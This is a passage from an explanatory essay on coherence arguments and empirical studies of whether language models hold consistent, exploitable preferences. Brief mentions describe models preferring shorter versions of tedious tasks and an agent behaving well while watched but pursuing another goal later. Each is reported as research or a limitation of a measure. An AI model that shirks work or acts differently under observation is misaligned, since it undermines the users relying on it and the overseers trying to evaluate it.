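Bales concludes that full immunity to exploitation probably isn't worth what it would take to achieve, so we shouldn't expect agents to have it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite him in arguing that maximising expected utility isn't always resource-rational. But Bales accepts that the risk of exploitation will push agents towards coherence, especially in situations they often meet. An agent might avoid only the kinds of exploitation that people can carry out, a possibility he connects with Yudkowsky. It would then look coherent in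 most of its dealings with us, even if a cleverer trader could exploit it.

### A force towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also defends a claim about what is likely, not certain. She accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant, because an agent can look coherent without being coherent. In her example, two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but the second couple has a reason to settle the dispute and will probably drive off.

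She applies this to an imaginary shopping assistant. It agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for less than they could have had for $5. The assistant might have wanted this series of purchases. But if it wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs these differently in each comparison, its choices are flawed by its own standards. It might notice and change its preferences, its developers might retrain it, or it might lose its users to a rival that wastes less of their money.

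Grace expects such changes to leave an agent much as it was, but less conflicted. If it has been indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire. She also expects it to pursue its goals more effectively, because it no longer works against itself.

Sometimes the force comes from outside the agent. An agent that values red balls at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days has no conflict to resolve if it really cares what day it is. But if its owner has refused to pay $13 for a red ball, and the agent buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the owner has a reason to retrain it. The axioms don't specify which way to repair an inconsistency, but an owner can decide. For example, if Omar's booking program keeps booking him a room above the nightclub, he can tell its developers that the photographs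 are the problem.

Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. It has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and many of us still make the choices Allais described. Training might work much faster than evolution, so we have to look at the agents training has produced.

### Asking language models to choose

A language model is a program trained to produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many recent models can either answer at once or write out reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, compare a one-token answer to fast human thinking. The comparison is loose, because the same network produces both kinds of answer and might compare consequences before producing the first token. Still, a model can give different answers to the same question depending on whether it writes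 out reasoning first.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two possible outcomes they would prefer, with "A" or "B" as the only allowed answers. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a preference here is the probability that a model names one outcome over the other.

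Mazeika and colleagues then looked for cycles among sets of three outcomes. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles. The rate fell as models grew, to below 1 per cent in the largest. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness. This is weak evidence, since a model that must name one option has no way to indicate that it can't compare the options.

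The researchers also fitted a utility to each outcome. In their formula, the utility of x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μₓ, with variance σₓ², and

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model names the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time. The formula fitted larger models better.

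Naming a preferred outcome has no consequences for a model, because it doesn't receive that outcome. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models start the task they chose. In one experiment, each model saw 900 pairs drawn from 200 questions, most of them from Quora, and had to answer the question it picked. In another, it chose between pieces of professional work from a benchmark called GDPval and began the one it picked. The researchers cut the work off after 300 tokens to save money, but did not warn the models.

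On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (r = −0.67). But some models tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever GDPval task came first by odds of 257 to 1. Because the researchers put the options in random order, a model that always picked the first would produce as many cycles as one that chose at random. When they left out the models with strong position biases, the correlation was −0.60 on Quora and −0.25 on GDPval, and the GDPval result could easily be chance (p = 0.42).

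Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, because a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from the position of the options or from conflicting values. They are right if we want to know whether a model's choices fit together. But the filtered figures matter for the prediction about training, because they suggest that part of the improvement came from removing the crude habit of choosing by position.

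The preferences that became more coherent weren't always ones a developer would want. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, and the difference was larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues doubt that any company trained for this. Pressure towards coherence can make an agent's preferences consistent without making them the ones its developers intended.

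### Near-perfect rankings and sensitive answers

In a narrow task, models can rank options almost perfectly and still respond to things that shouldn't matter. Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models choices between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and another with an expected return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. Where they had access to a model's internals, they measured its preferences by the scores it gave each possible token before choosing one. For closed models, they estimated preferences from repeated choices.

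The rankings scored at or near the maximum for transitivity. But moving an investment to another place in the list could change the investment's score, and adding a third investment that was plainly worse could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other. These changes affected a model's choice only when the model was close to indifferent.

Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to follow a utility function with a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices matched the target closely. So developers can train a model towards a particular utility function when they know which one they want and the options have only two features, though moral choices are harder to reduce to two numbers.

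In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models could rank violations of seven moral principles, including loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical safety. Each model read two short descriptions of wrongdoing and answered "1" or "2" to say which was worse. The researchers switched reasoning off and measured the model's preference by the probability it gave each number as its first token. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of choices for each model, or 60 in all.

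They applied three tests. A set could fit one ranking if the model followed it at least half the time on every pair, or fit it decisively if the model followed it at least 90 per cent of the time. Or the set could fit a fixed mixture of rankings, the possibility that Regenwetter and colleagues tested in people with the triangle inequality. (With seven options, there are further conditions to check.)

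| Test | All sets (of 60) | GPT-5.2's sets (of 12) | Models that passed after pooling (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 36 | 10 | 4 |
| One ranking, followed decisively | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| A fixed mixture of rankings | 13 | 5 | 4 |

The first row's failure rate is much higher than Mazeika and colleagues' cycle rate of under 1 per cent, but the test is stricter. Seven principles form 35 sets of three, and a cycle in any of them counts as failure. If 1 per cent of the threes were cycles, up to 35 per cent of the sets of seven could fail, and here 40 per cent did. Choosing by coin toss would pass only about once in 416 attempts.

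The mixture test is a bigger problem for a fitted utility function. Mazeika and colleagues' formula describes a mixture of rankings, since each draw of the utilities puts the outcomes in some order. No such formula can exactly fit the 47 sets that failed the test. But the researchers read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from a sample, so even a small departure from a mixture can count as a failure.

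Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, the model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst kind of wrongdoing in one order and the second least bad in the other. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders and all six levels of severity, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same moral ranking, which they call an artefact of averaging.

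Suppose a model judges a theft worse than a lie 80 per cent of the time when the theft comes first, and 40 per cent of the time when it comes second. The average is 60 per cent, so theft ranks as worse than lying in the pooled data. That ranking may reflect a real tendency that the order partly hides. But a person who asks the question sees only one order, and a trader can choose which one. Pooling across severity levels is harder to defend, because the descriptions themselves change, and human raters found the physical-harm examples more serious than the disloyalty examples at every level.

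### What reasoning adds

In Wang and colleagues' sample, models that reasoned before answering had smaller position biases. On GDPval, their average bias was equivalent to picking the favoured position about 64 per cent of the time when two tasks were equally attractive, compared with 92 per cent for models that didn't reason. The reasoning models were also mostly more capable, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

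Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested reasoning more directly, using the four expected-utility axioms. For completeness, they asked each question, such as whether the model preferred $100 today or $105 tomorrow, twice with the options swapped. They counted a violation if the model changed its choice or said it couldn't decide. For transitivity, they looked for cycles in the model's preferences among three options, some of them moral. Continuity required the model to switch its choice exactly once as the chance of the better prize rose. For example, it might choose between $20 for certain and a gamble on $30 or $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five percentage points. Independence required the model to keep its preference between two gambles after the researchers mixed the same third option into both.

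Models from several families complied with the axioms more often when they reasoned first. But the continuity and independence questions told the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model could pass by following that instruction and doing the arithmetic, so those results are weak evidence about whether it had coherent preferences of its own. The completeness and transitivity questions didn't always state a goal, but the completeness test partly measured position bias, which reasoning could reduce without changing what the model values.

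Reasoning also left some exploitable patterns in place. Qwen3-4B, the small model that Tak and colleagues studied most closely, set lower prices for selling objects than for buying them. If a model would sell a mug for $4 and buy it back for $6, a trader could take $2 from it each time. People usually ask more to sell an object than they would pay to buy it, which may make them miss some good trades but doesn't let anyone exploit them this way.

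Emotional prompts also changed Qwen3-4B's choices. When the researchers told it to act afraid, it turned down nearly every gamble. When told to act angry, it accepted more gambles, including some worth less on average than the sure alternative. The prompts reduced compliance with the axioms only a little. But a trader who could write part of the prompt might make the model act angry and sell it a gamble, then make it act afraid and buy the gamble back for less. As with Omar, most of the loss would come from switching between two ways of choosing.

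A model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its answer. In one transcript, the model had to choose between $20 and $30. After discussing at length whether an AI can receive money, it concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

### Longer reasoning and less predictable errors

If reasoning improves compliance with the axioms, it seems odd that longer reasoning could make a model more of a mess. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, report something close to this. They asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things on different attempts. They ran each model many times on the same question, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

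error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. They define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the error. Here is how it works when the right answer is 10:

| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| Half 7, half 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
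| Half 9, half 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Half 10, half 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The models, which were among the most advanced in the summer of 2025, answered questions about science and AI safety and fixed software. In all three kinds of task, variance made up a larger share of the error on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more incoherent.

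This doesn't show that extra reasoning causes the inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer when it has already gone wrong. When the researchers allowed more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more reliably, since averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to a quarter of that of a single answer. An agent can't average its actions this way if it can't undo them.

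Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers see this as a sign that models learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably, and suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

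Critics objected that the abstract gave too much weight to the cases where larger models did worse. They also objected to the word "incoherence", because a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0 per cent for incoherence, while one that is almost perfect can score 100. They found it unsurprising that harder tasks produce more random mistakes. One critic added that varying one's moves is sometimes the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, and that a measure based on variation could wrongly count this as a fault.

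Hägele and colleagues say they are mainly interested in what errors are like, not how common they are. That answers part of the complaint, because an agent that fails in a different way each time is not steadily pursuing a wrong goal. But the measure needs a known right answer, so it provides little evidence about open-ended aims. It would also miss an agent that behaved well while researchers were watching and pursued another goal later. The results are better evidence about how these models fail on tests than about how agents with much greater capabilities would fail.

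The results don't contradict the finding that reasoning improves compliance with the axioms, because error-incoherence isn't a violation of an axiom. A model that chose A over B, B over C, and C over A on every run would have no variance, but its preferences would form a cycle. Like the adviser who picks whichever meeting place is nearest, a model could also vary without having a cycle on any day, if it followed one coherent ranking on Monday and another on Tuesday. A rise in error-incoherence also doesn't mean that a model has become less accurate. Suppose the correct answer is 10, and reasoning moves a model from always answering 13 to answering 10 or 12 equally often. Its mean squared error would fall from 9 to 2, while its error-incoherence would rise from 0 to 50 per cent.

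Variation between runs can still cost money. Two runs of a betting program that value the same ticket differently may be no more irrational than Priya and Ben, but a bookmaker can profit from them in the same way, and the company that owns the program pays for both. The company has a reason to train the difference away if the losses exceed the cost of training.
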